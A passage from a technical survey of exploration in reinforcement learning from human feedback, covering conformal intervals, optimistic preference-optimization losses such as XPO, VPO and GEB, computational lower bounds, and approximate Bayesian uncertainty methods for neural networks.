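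The bound on the localized dimension requires an activation function whose slope stays above zero, so it does not cover the ReLU. Localization alone would not remove the exponential for ReLU networks either, because the bumps in Li and colleagues' construction can be arbitrarily low, and low bumps lie close to the true function. As the bumps get lower, more of them fit on the sphere.

### Conformal prediction

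Conformal prediction provides valid intervals for any neural network, however it was trained. It sets aside, say, 99 examples that the network did not train on and records the size of the network's error on each. It then takes the 90th smallest of these errors, $q$, and gives the interval from $f(x) - q$ to $f(x) + q$ for each new input $x$, where $f(x)$ is the network's prediction. If the new example is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally probable, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The interval therefore contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 90%. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it avoids the difficulties described above.

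The 90% is an average over inputs, so the intervals may hold for every input of a common type and fail for every input of a rare type, provided the rare type makes up less than a tenth of the total. The reward confined to a cap is an extreme case. A network that always outputs zero makes no errors on the 99 random actions, so $q = 0$ and every interval consists of the single value zero. These intervals are correct for all but a $2.6\times10^{-18}$ share of actions, but they are wrong for the actions in the cap, which are the only ones worth finding. The intervals for linear models are much stronger in this respect, because they hold for all actions at once.

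Conformal intervals also cover the outcome, not the expected reward. On the prompt about a fair coin, a 90% interval must include both 0 and 1 however many tosses the learner has seen. With a bonus based on the interval's width, the learner would keep returning to the coin.

Exploration also undermines exchangeability. The 99 examples came from past choices, while the learner selects the next action because its upper limit is high. Among many candidates, the network tends to overestimate the reward of the action with the highest limit, so its errors are larger on selected actions than on past ones.

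Weighted conformal prediction relaxes this assumption by weighting each past example by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Researchers have extended this to several rounds of feedback, in which each choice depends on earlier results. The weights require the learner's choice probabilities, which a randomized policy provides. But if the new policy favors actions that the old one almost never took, the new input carries nearly all the weight, and the only valid interval includes every possible reward. This interval correctly reflects the lack of information, but it doesn't distinguish one unfamiliar action from another.

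Adaptive conformal inference widens its intervals after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chose. This guarantee covers only the average over time, not the probability of a miss on an individual input. A learner could therefore miss on every novel action and compensate with needlessly wide intervals on familiar ones, but exploration needs reliable intervals most on novel actions.

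### From worst cases to trained networks

The impossibility proofs cover all settings of a network's weights. No algorithm can guarantee efficient exploration for every reward that a small ReLU network can express, so any useful guarantee must assume something more. The proofs don't show how often realistic rewards resemble a bump in an otherwise flat landscape. In the proof by Dong and colleagues, the bump lies in a direction the given algorithm is likely to miss, and observations elsewhere give no clue to its position. Rewards for text differ in this respect, because a response that nearly answers a question usually resembles one that answers it fully.

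Pretraining also makes some reward functions far more plausible than others, which can drastically reduce the eluder dimension. Li and colleagues note that a class of $N$ functions has an eluder dimension of at most $N - 1$, whatever the functions are. If pretraining narrowed the plausible rewards to a thousand candidates, a learner without noise would face at most 999 surprises, even if every candidate were a bump in 100 dimensions. Nobody has shown that pretraining narrows the candidates in this way, or how to list them. The tangent-kernel results do not address this question because their networks start from random weights.

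Some real tasks come close to the worst case. A verifiable reward is zero for almost all possible texts, so a learner that sampled texts uniformly would never see a reward of 1. But a language model does not sample uniformly. If it already gives correct responses a total probability of 1%, it needs about a hundred samples on average to find one, regardless of the number of dimensions. If that probability is $10^{-18}$, the calculation for the small cap applies almost unchanged.

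## Proofs about language models: exploring without an explicit uncertainty estimate

Fine-tuning a language model starts from a reference policy and penalizes distance from it. General problems with neural networks lack this structure. In 2024, three groups used it to build optimism into the training loss, which avoids computing a confidence interval for any response. Under certain assumptions, their methods provably need little feedback. Later proofs show that the difficulty is then computation rather than feedback.

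### A policy that encodes a reward

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For one prompt $x$, fine-tuning maximizes

$$J_x(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

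To find the best policy, let $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and let $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Writing $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and combining the logarithms gives

$$J_x(\pi, r) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$. The best policy is therefore $\pi_r$, the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and its value is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

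Suppose the reference policy writes response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.739, so $Z = 1.639$, and the best policy writes A with probability 0.549 and B with probability 0.451. From these probabilities, $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is −0.247 for A and 0.753 for B. These are the original rewards minus $\beta\log Z = 0.247$, and they still differ by 1.

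Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this identity to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Let $\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ be the policy's implicit reward. The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is

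$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_+) - \hat r_\pi(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $y_+$ is the preferred response and $y_-$ is the other one. Nothing is lost by working with implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, each reward function equals exactly one implicit reward plus a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

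Unlike the policy ensembles built on the same identity, the methods below use a single policy and no uncertainty estimate.

### The cost of passive exploration

Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a comparison between them, refits the policy to all comparisons so far and repeats. Exploration is passive, because new responses come only from the policy's own randomness. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail even when there are only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best penalized value. That is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$.

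In the proof, the reference policy gives the better response so little probability that the learner is unlikely to sample it. A small $\beta$ lets the best policy move far from the reference policy, but it doesn't help the learner find out where to move. The default in the DPO paper, $\beta = 0.1$, is outside the range of values that the proof covers, although a value of $\beta$ means little unless the scale of the rewards is known.

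### Optimism in the training loss

A learner can be optimistic about whole reward functions instead of computing an upper limit for each response. Among the reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, it prefers the one that promises the highest value to the best policy, and it then follows that policy. As a training objective, this is

$$\min_r\ \Big\{L(r) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_\pi J_x(\pi,r)\big]\Big\},$$

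where $L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. Where data are scarce, a reward can rise at little cost in fit, so this trade-off does the work of a confidence interval.

The bonus in this objective equals the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$. Adding 10 to every reward increases the bonus by 10 but leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a learner could improve its objective this way forever without exploring.

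Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, solve this by requiring the rewards to average zero over a fixed distribution of responses, the calibration distribution $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Since $r = \hat r_\pi + \beta\log Z$, averaging both sides over $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ shows that the average of $\beta\log Z$ equals minus the average of $\hat r_\pi$. The objective of value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) then involves only the policy:

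$$\min_\pi\ \Big\{L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The added term lowers the probability of the calibration responses, which leaves more probability for other responses. With the opposite sign, the term makes the policy cautious, which is useful for training on a fixed dataset.

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, samples one response of each pair from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. It then minimizes

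$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

which takes one changed line in a DPO program. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), subtract the reference policy's expected reward from the bonus, so that any shift cancels, and arrive at the same kind of term. VPO also gives this term, up to constants, if its calibration distribution is the reference policy.

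To see how this produces exploration, suppose three responses have reference probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Many comparisons have shown that the first two are equally good, and nobody has compared the third with anything. As long as the first two remain equally likely, changing the third response's probability doesn't affect the DPO loss. It does affect the average of $\log\pi$ over reference responses, which is −0.78 at the reference policy. Raising the third response's probability to 0.40 lowers the average to −1.20, while reducing it to 0.001 lowers the average only to −0.82. Minimizing the full loss therefore favors trying the third response often, without any estimate of its uncertainty.

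In the same example, the added term is highest exactly at the reference policy and falls in both directions, so training that starts there and moves downhill may make the third response even rarer. A loss with such a hump is non-convex, and following its slope may not lead to the lowest point. The guarantees for XPO assume that training finds the lowest point. Xie and colleagues expect finding it to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

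### Guarantees and assumptions

The theorem for XPO states that after $T$ comparisons the best of the trained policies falls short of the best penalized value by at most a constant times

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{class}}\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the range of the rewards and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the class $\Pi$ contains the best penalized policy, and that $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ never exceeds $V/\beta$ in size for any policy in the class.

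The coverability $C_{\text{class}}$ is the smallest $C$ such that some fixed distribution gives every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. With two possible responses, the uniform distribution gives each a probability of one half, so $C_{\text{class}}$ is at most 2. XPO therefore avoids the exponentially many samples that online DPO needs in that problem, however small the reference policy's probability for the better response.

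Coverability plays a role similar to the eluder dimension's, and it can be just as large. Suppose that for each of $N$ responses the class contains a policy that almost always writes it. The fixed distribution must then give each response a probability of about $1/C_{\text{class}}$, and since probabilities sum to 1, $C_{\text{class}}$ is about $N$. The theorem is useful only if the policies in the class are similar enough to keep $C_{\text{class}}$ small, and it does not show that this holds for a language model whose weights can all change.

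The factor $e^{2R}$ also multiplies the required number of comparisons by $e^{4R}$, or about $5\times10^8$ for $R = 5$, because the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. When one response nearly always wins, more comparisons provide little information about how much higher its reward is. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* reduces the dependence on $R$ from exponential to polynomial, which answers a question that Xie and colleagues had left open.

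The guarantee for VPO is narrower. It assumes that the reward is linear in $d$ fixed features and that the parameter vectors have length at most $B$. Regret is then of order

$$e^{2B+B/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The growth with $\sqrt{T}$ matches that of the UCB rule with explicit intervals, but the constant does not. For $B = 1$ the exponential factor is about 160,000 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $2\times10^{44}$ when $\beta = 0.01$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a fixed calibration distribution determines which reward differences the optimism emphasizes, and that this can hinder exploration. It describes a refinement by Li and Yan that calibrates on the current policy instead, which avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ at the price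 of a slower rate in $T$.

In simulated bandit problems, Cen and colleagues found that VPO with a suitable $\alpha$ had slightly higher regret than plain reward fitting in the first 100 iterations but lower regret in the long run. They used $\beta = 1$ with ten actions and $\beta = 5$ with fifty, well above the small values where passive exploration fails.

### A bonus that leaves the policy unchanged

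Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, object that the basic form of the optimistic bonus has no effect. Their lemma compares a reward model that minimizes $L(r)$ with one that minimizes

$$L(r) - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_\pi J_x(\pi,r)\big],$$

where $\kappa$ now stands for the strength of the bonus and $r$ may be any function. The lemma states that fine-tuning on either reward model, with the same KL penalty, yields the same set of policies.

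The proof starts from the value of the inner maximum, which is $\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The next step replaces $r$ with the implicit reward $\hat r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the policy it produces, which is possible because implicit rewards represent all reward functions up to a shift. The sum then becomes

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_y\pi(y\mid x) = 1.$$

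Its logarithm is zero, so the bonus is zero for every policy. Only the DPO loss remains, which is the same loss used to train the reward model without a bonus, written in terms of the policy.

The proof covers the shift only briefly. Any reward function can be written as $\hat r_\pi(x,y) + s(x)$ for some policy $\pi$ and shift $s$. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on $\pi$, while the bonus equals $\kappa$ times the average of $s(x)$. The combined objective therefore has no minimum, because $s$ can grow without limit. But for any given shift, the bonus does not affect $\pi$, so the lemma's main point still holds.

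The lemma covers only this unrestricted bonus under the ordinary KL penalty, and none of the three earlier methods trains on that bonus. Cen and colleagues write down the same maximum, but they point out the problem with shifts and impose calibration before deriving their loss. In SELM, subtracting the reference policy's reward leaves a term in $\log\pi$ that depends on the policy, and the XPO loss contains such a term from the start. Li, Oh and Li attribute the unrestricted form to VPO and SELM but acknowledge that the losses used in practice differ from it and remain effective.

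VPO has also been criticized for using rejected responses in place of the calibration distribution when it trains language models. This breaks the theorem's assumption that the distribution is fixed and independent of the algorithm. However, the requirement that rewards average zero is harmless, because adding a constant to the rewards can always satisfy it.

Under other penalties, the unrestricted bonus works against exploration. If the penalty is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's, the bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over reference responses. That average is highest when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so maximizing it pulls the policy back toward the reference policy it started from. XPO instead minimizes nearly the same expression.

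### The proposed repair and its experiments

Li, Oh and Li call a bonus optimistic if it raises a response's probability more when past policies sampled that response less often. In practice, they use the reference policy in place of the past policies. Their fix, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), adds a term to the reward that offsets the effect of the penalty. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the resulting bonus is the average of $u(\pi(y\mid x))$ over responses sampled from the reference policy, where $u$ can be any decreasing function that stays above a fixed constant. They test versions based on $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$. Choosing $-\log\pi$ gives the term in XPO and SELM, so those methods already satisfy the condition.

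This kind of optimism favors responses that the reference policy rarely writes, even when there is little uncertainty about their quality. It encourages such a response equally whether nobody has tried it or a thousand comparisons have shown it to be bad. The elliptical bonus would have shrunk after those comparisons, but here only the DPO loss restrains the policy. The theorem for GEB establishes the condition on the bonus but does not bound regret.

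In the main experiments, Li, Oh and Li trained two language models for three iterations each on prompts from the UltraFeedback collection, with a reward model choosing between responses. They then measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the original model on held-out prompts. With the KL penalty, the win rates in percent were:

| Training loss | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
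|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB with $-\pi$ | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB with $1/\pi$ | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB with $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 79.71 | 74.98 |

The GEB versions beat DPO by 1.2 to 2.6 points, but they beat the best earlier method by at most 1.3, and one only ties with XPO. The paper's table gives no error margins. It also lists results for the unrestricted bonus, which are identical to DPO's. The lemma implies this because the two losses are the same, so it is not a separate test. Responses were hardly more varied with GEB. Distinct two-word sequences made up 27.0% of the total with DPO and 26.9% to 27.4% with GEB.

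A further experiment on mathematics problems shows larger gains. The researchers removed about 5,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. Correct answers were rarer on these problems, which is where an exploration bonus should help most. Average pass@16 on three test sets was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with GEB. On OlympiadBench, it was 57.8% with DPO and at least 64.6% with GEB. The comparison does not include XPO, VPO or SELM, so it does not show that the new bonuses are better than the old ones.

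Li, Oh and Li presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, and there seems to be no published reply. Other recent work returns to explicit uncertainty estimates. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds a bonus derived from confidence bounds. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) computes its bonus from past data, on the grounds that bonuses such as XPO's are hard to estimate accurately when those data cover few responses.

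### One response in a million

Even if a training loss expresses optimism correctly, someone still has to minimize it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study the cost of this in a simple setting. Their policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top h(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

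where $h(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ fixed features. These linear softmax policies are a simplified model of fine-tuning in which every layer of the network except the last stays frozen. Reward differences are linear in the features, so the elliptical formula applies, and computing the uncertainty of any response takes a few matrix operations.

The analysis counts two costs separately. One is the number of responses for which the learner obtains a reward, and the other is the number it samples from a model. The learner discovers a response's features only by sampling it. What links the two costs is base-model coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy gives to good responses. Foster and colleagues measure it by

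$$C_{\text{base}} = \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best penalized policy. A large value means poor base-model coverage.

Suppose one response to a prompt earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference policy produces the good response with probability one in a million. With $\beta = 1/30$, the best penalized policy multiplies the good response's weight by $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$, so it almost always produces that response. $C_{\text{base}}$ is then about a million, which is also the average number of samples from the reference policy until the response first appears. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is only about 22,000, so the best penalized policy produces the good response about 2% of the time and $C_{\text{base}}$ is about 22,000.

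Online DPO obtains feedback on every response it samples. In the worst case, it needs on the order of $\min(C_{\text{base}}, e^{R/\beta})$ rewards, which is about a million in the example with $\beta = 1/30$. XPO needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalized value. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even if the good response has probability one in a trillion.

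No algorithm can save on samples in the same way. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm must either obtain rewards for a number of responses equal to at least an eighth of all those possible or, in the worst case, sample of the order of

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ C_{\text{base}}\big\}$$

responses, if rewards have a range of 1. This holds even if the algorithm can sample from $\pi_\theta$ for any $\theta$ it likes. The proof hides a single good response. A policy $\pi_\theta$ is likely to write it only if $\theta$ points almost exactly in the right direction, much as an action earned a reward only inside the small cap on the sphere. The algorithm can search through directions, whose number grows exponentially with $d$, or sample from the reference policy until the response appears.

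With $\beta = 1/30$ and 25,000 features, the lower bound is on the order of a million samples. XPO's guarantee is no better at that size, because $d^2$ is already about $6\times10^8$. The lower bound can exceed $d^2$ when the good response is rarer and $\beta$ is smaller. For example, if the good response has a probability of one in a trillion, $\beta = 1/55$ and there are 170,000 features, the lower bound is on the order of $10^{12}$ samples, while $d^2$ is about $3\times10^{10}$.

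### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards. Its number of samples grows with $C_{\text{base}}$ only as the lower bound requires. It first samples many pairs of responses from the reference policy. For each pair, it takes the difference $v$ between the two responses' feature vectors and computes the width $\sqrt{v^\top S^{-1}v}$, where $S$ summarizes the pairs selected so far. It obtains rewards for the pair and adds the pair to $S$ only if the width exceeds a threshold. The selected pairs are the spanner, a small set that covers the directions in feature space that matter for the best policy.

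The elliptic potential lemma limits how many pairs can pass this test. With ten features, difference vectors of length at most 1, $\lambda = 1$ and a threshold of 0.5, at most about 265 pairs can ever pass, even if the algorithm samples billions. The algorithm still has to sample the one-in-a-million response, but it doesn't need feedback on each of the million others. If the rare response's features resemble those of selected responses, the linear model can predict its reward without a query.

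In its second phase, SpannerSampling repeatedly estimates $\theta$ by least squares and uses the estimate to choose new responses. It samples candidates from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward relative to a comparison response. If the width of that prediction exceeds the threshold, the algorithm sets $\hat r$ to zero. This is the opposite of an optimistic bonus, because the algorithm ignores uncertain predictions even when they are promising. It can do so because the first phase has already covered the important directions. Ignoring uncertain predictions also keeps the acceptance rate from falling far below $1/C_{\text{base}}$.

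When $\varepsilon$ is at most $\beta$, the number of rewards is on the order of $R^2d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on $C_{\text{base}}$. The number of samples is on the order of $C_{\text{base}}R^2/\beta^2$ times the square of the number of rewards. The final policy still filters samples from the reference policy, so even after training, a single response can take on the order of $C_{\text{base}}$ samples, or about a million in the example.

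### Why a better loss cannot match it

Online DPO, XPO, VPO and SELM all find a policy by minimizing a loss and then sample responses from that policy. In the linear softmax setting, Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if it obtains rewards only for responses sampled from some $\pi_\theta$. Any method that changes only the training loss is proper. SpannerSampling is not proper, because its filtering produces distributions that no single $\theta$ would give.

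Foster and colleagues prove that no proper algorithm can both keep its number of rewards polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and run in time polynomial in $d$, $e^{1/\beta}$ and $1/\varepsilon$. SpannerSampling, which is not proper, can do both, since $C_{\text{base}}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards have a range of 1. The proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices.

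The proof turns such a logic problem into a fine-tuning problem. Each response represents a clause, such as "a and not b and c", and each $\theta$ assigns true or false to every variable. The proof constructs the features so that a policy writes an uninformative response almost every time unless its $\theta$ makes a large share of the clauses true. Finding a policy that explores usefully therefore requires approximately solving the logic problem. XPO would need few rewards here, but no efficient method can minimize its loss in every such case.

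Exploration is thus computationally hard even in a setting where uncertainty is easy to compute. The elliptical formula gives the uncertainty of a response only once the learner has that response. To find one with high uncertainty or high optimistic value among all possible texts, the learner relies mainly on sampling from a model, and low-probability responses take many samples to find.

Searching token by token can require far fewer samples. Suppose the one good response has 20 tokens and the reference policy gives each correct token a probability of one half, given the tokens before it. The whole response then has a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, even though no single token is unlikely. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that explores from partial responses. Its number of samples depends on the largest ratio between the best policy's and the reference policy's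 probabilities for a single token, which is at most 2 in this example. They assume that the best penalized policy is itself a linear softmax at every token, which does not follow from linear rewards, and the other factors in the bound are much larger than for SpannerSampling.

Both algorithms depend on fixed features. Foster and colleagues call an extension to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question they leave open, and they expect it to require a different notion of a spanner.

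## How the practical approximations are built

The elliptical formula requires fixed features. When all of a network's weights can change, practical methods replace the exact Bayesian posterior with an approximation that is feasible to compute. These methods differ mainly in which properties of the exact posterior they lose.

### The exact answer and its cost

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the weights $w$ and uses the data $D$ to turn it into a posterior. The prediction for an input $x$ then averages over every possible setting of the weights:

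$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Settings that fit the data well count for more in this average. Epistemic uncertainty is high where plausible settings make different predictions.

A normal approximation to the posterior of a large network is too large to store in full, because its covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. For a language model with nine billion weights, that is about $8\times10^{19}$ entries, or 160 million terabytes at 16 bits each. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior during training, often keeps only a mean and a variance for each weight. This doubles the number of trained parameters, but it treats all the weights as independent. A normal distribution also has a single peak, so it cannot represent the many peaks of a large network's posterior, which are separated by weight settings that fit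 the data badly.

One way to save memory is to keep only a few complete sets of weights. Ten 16-bit copies of the nine-billion-weight model take about 180 GB, and training them takes several times more memory. Another way is to model uncertainty in only a small part of the network. If the last layer takes 4,096 features as input and outputs a single score, its covariance matrix has about 17 million entries and fits in 34 MB.

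### Deep ensembles and the bootstrap

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) give each network different random starting weights and a different order of examples, then average the predictions. This average replaces the integral over all settings of the weights. They recommend five networks by default. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the method's success to the posterior having many peaks, because networks with different starting weights tend to end up near different peaks.

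An optimistic learner can add a multiple of the ensemble members' standard deviation to their average prediction. A learner using Thompson sampling picks one member at random and takes the action with the highest predicted value under that member. A small ensemble can easily miss an unlikely possibility. If a neglected action has a 5% chance of being the best, there is a 60% chance that it is not the best action in any of ten independent posterior draws.

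The bootstrap is an older way to make ensemble members differ. Each member trains on $N$ examples drawn with replacement from the original $N$, so it gets only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, since random starting weights already made the members differ and neural networks benefit from more data.

A more serious flaw for exploration is that the bootstrap can miss uncertainty about actions that have always failed. If an action has failed on all five of its tries, every resampled dataset contains only failures for that action, so all members can predict that it never works. A learner that began with all success rates equally likely would still assign a 26% probability to the true rate being above 20%. The problem is worst for a language model that has never earned a verifiable reward, because every member can fit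 its data perfectly by predicting zero for all responses.

Disagreement between ensemble members may also collapse as networks grow, as Kirsch (2024) reports in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. Kirsch suggests this happens because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If each member averaged 100 independent sub-models, for example, the spread between members would be a tenth of the spread between sub-models. Kirsch recovered some of the lost uncertainty by extracting diverse sub-models from a large network.

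### Randomized prior functions

The bootstrap lacks a prior, which would keep the members' predictions different where there are no data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supply one by giving each member a second network whose random weights never change. For member $k$, the algorithm draws this fixed network $p_k$, perturbs the data by resampling or adding noise, and trains an ordinary network $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the perturbed data. Where data are plentiful, $f_k$ has to compensate for $p_k$, so the members' predictions agree. Elsewhere the predictions can differ because the fixed networks differ.

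For linear models with normal noise and a normal prior, this kind of procedure gives exact draws from the posterior. Take the earlier example in which a learner observed the feature vector $(1,0)$ nine times with an average reward of 0.7, and set the noise and prior variances to 1. To produce one draw, the learner adds standard normal noise to each reward, draws a random vector $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, and finds the $\theta$ that minimizes

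$$\sum_{i=1}^{9}(\tilde r_i - \theta^\top h_i)^2 + \|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2,$$

where $\tilde r_i$ are the noisy rewards. The first entry of the solution is the sum of the nine noisy rewards and $\tilde\theta_1$, divided by 10. Over many draws it has mean 0.63 and variance $(9+1)/100 = 0.1$. No data bear on the second entry, so it equals $\tilde\theta_2$ and has variance 1. These are the squared widths that the exact formula gave.

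If the penalty instead pulled every draw toward zero, the variances would be 0.09 and 0, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty in the one direction for which it had no data.

In the linear case, the learner can also obtain these draws by fitting a correction to a fixed random function. For neural networks the two methods differ, and Osband and colleagues found that the method with the fixed function worked much better in reinforcement learning. They suggest the reason is that a network has far more weights than outputs, so it is more sensible to state prior beliefs about the outputs than about the weights.

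The linear proof does not carry over to neural networks, where the scale and shape of the fixed networks determine what counts as uncertain. If $p_k$ varies too little, the members' predictions converge too soon, and if it varies too much, the learner wastes time on bad actions. The trained network $f_k$ may also learn to cancel $p_k$ on inputs without data, which would remove the disagreement there too.

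### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any single unit. Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch off random units after training. It runs the same input through the network several times, with one set of weights but different units off each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted the method as a form of variational inference, in which the random on-off patterns substitute for draws from the posterior.

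But this spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues prove, in their paper on prior functions, that copying every example in a dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call the result "somewhat contrived", but the flaw appears even in a model with a single unit. Suppose the model predicts an action's reward as $\theta m$, where dropout sets $m$ to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Training by squared error sets $2\theta$ to the average observed reward. If that average is 0.7, half of the passes predict 0 and half predict 0.7, whether the average comes from five trials or five million.

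In a wide network, the effects of dropping individual units average out, so the spread of predictions is smaller, but it still depends on the dropout rate rather than the number of observations. Some later versions tune the rate to the data. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the dropout patterns produce only networks close to one trained solution, so the spread tends to be too small on unfamiliar inputs.

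### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation turns a trained network into a normal distribution over weights without retraining it. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes the steps. Training with a penalty on the squared size of the weights amounts to finding a peak of the posterior under a normal prior. At that peak, the approximation computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. The inverse of the Hessian is used as the covariance matrix, so the variance is small in directions where moving the weights quickly worsens the fit.

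Suppose a single weight represents one response's score lead over another, and people are evenly split over $n$ comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the second derivative is $n/4$, ignoring the prior, so the standard deviation is $2/\sqrt n$. It falls from 0.2 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000, whereas the uncertainty from dropout does not shrink with more data in this way.

The Hessian of a whole network has as many entries as the full covariance matrix. A diagonal approximation keeps one entry per weight and ignores all correlations. A Kronecker-factored approximation describes each layer with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries with about 34 million. The Kronecker-factored form keeps some correlations within each layer but, in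 its basic form, none between layers.

The last-layer version holds everything before the final layer fixed, which brings back the linear case. In *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, the Hessian for a linear output layer is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i s_i\, v_i v_i^\top,$$

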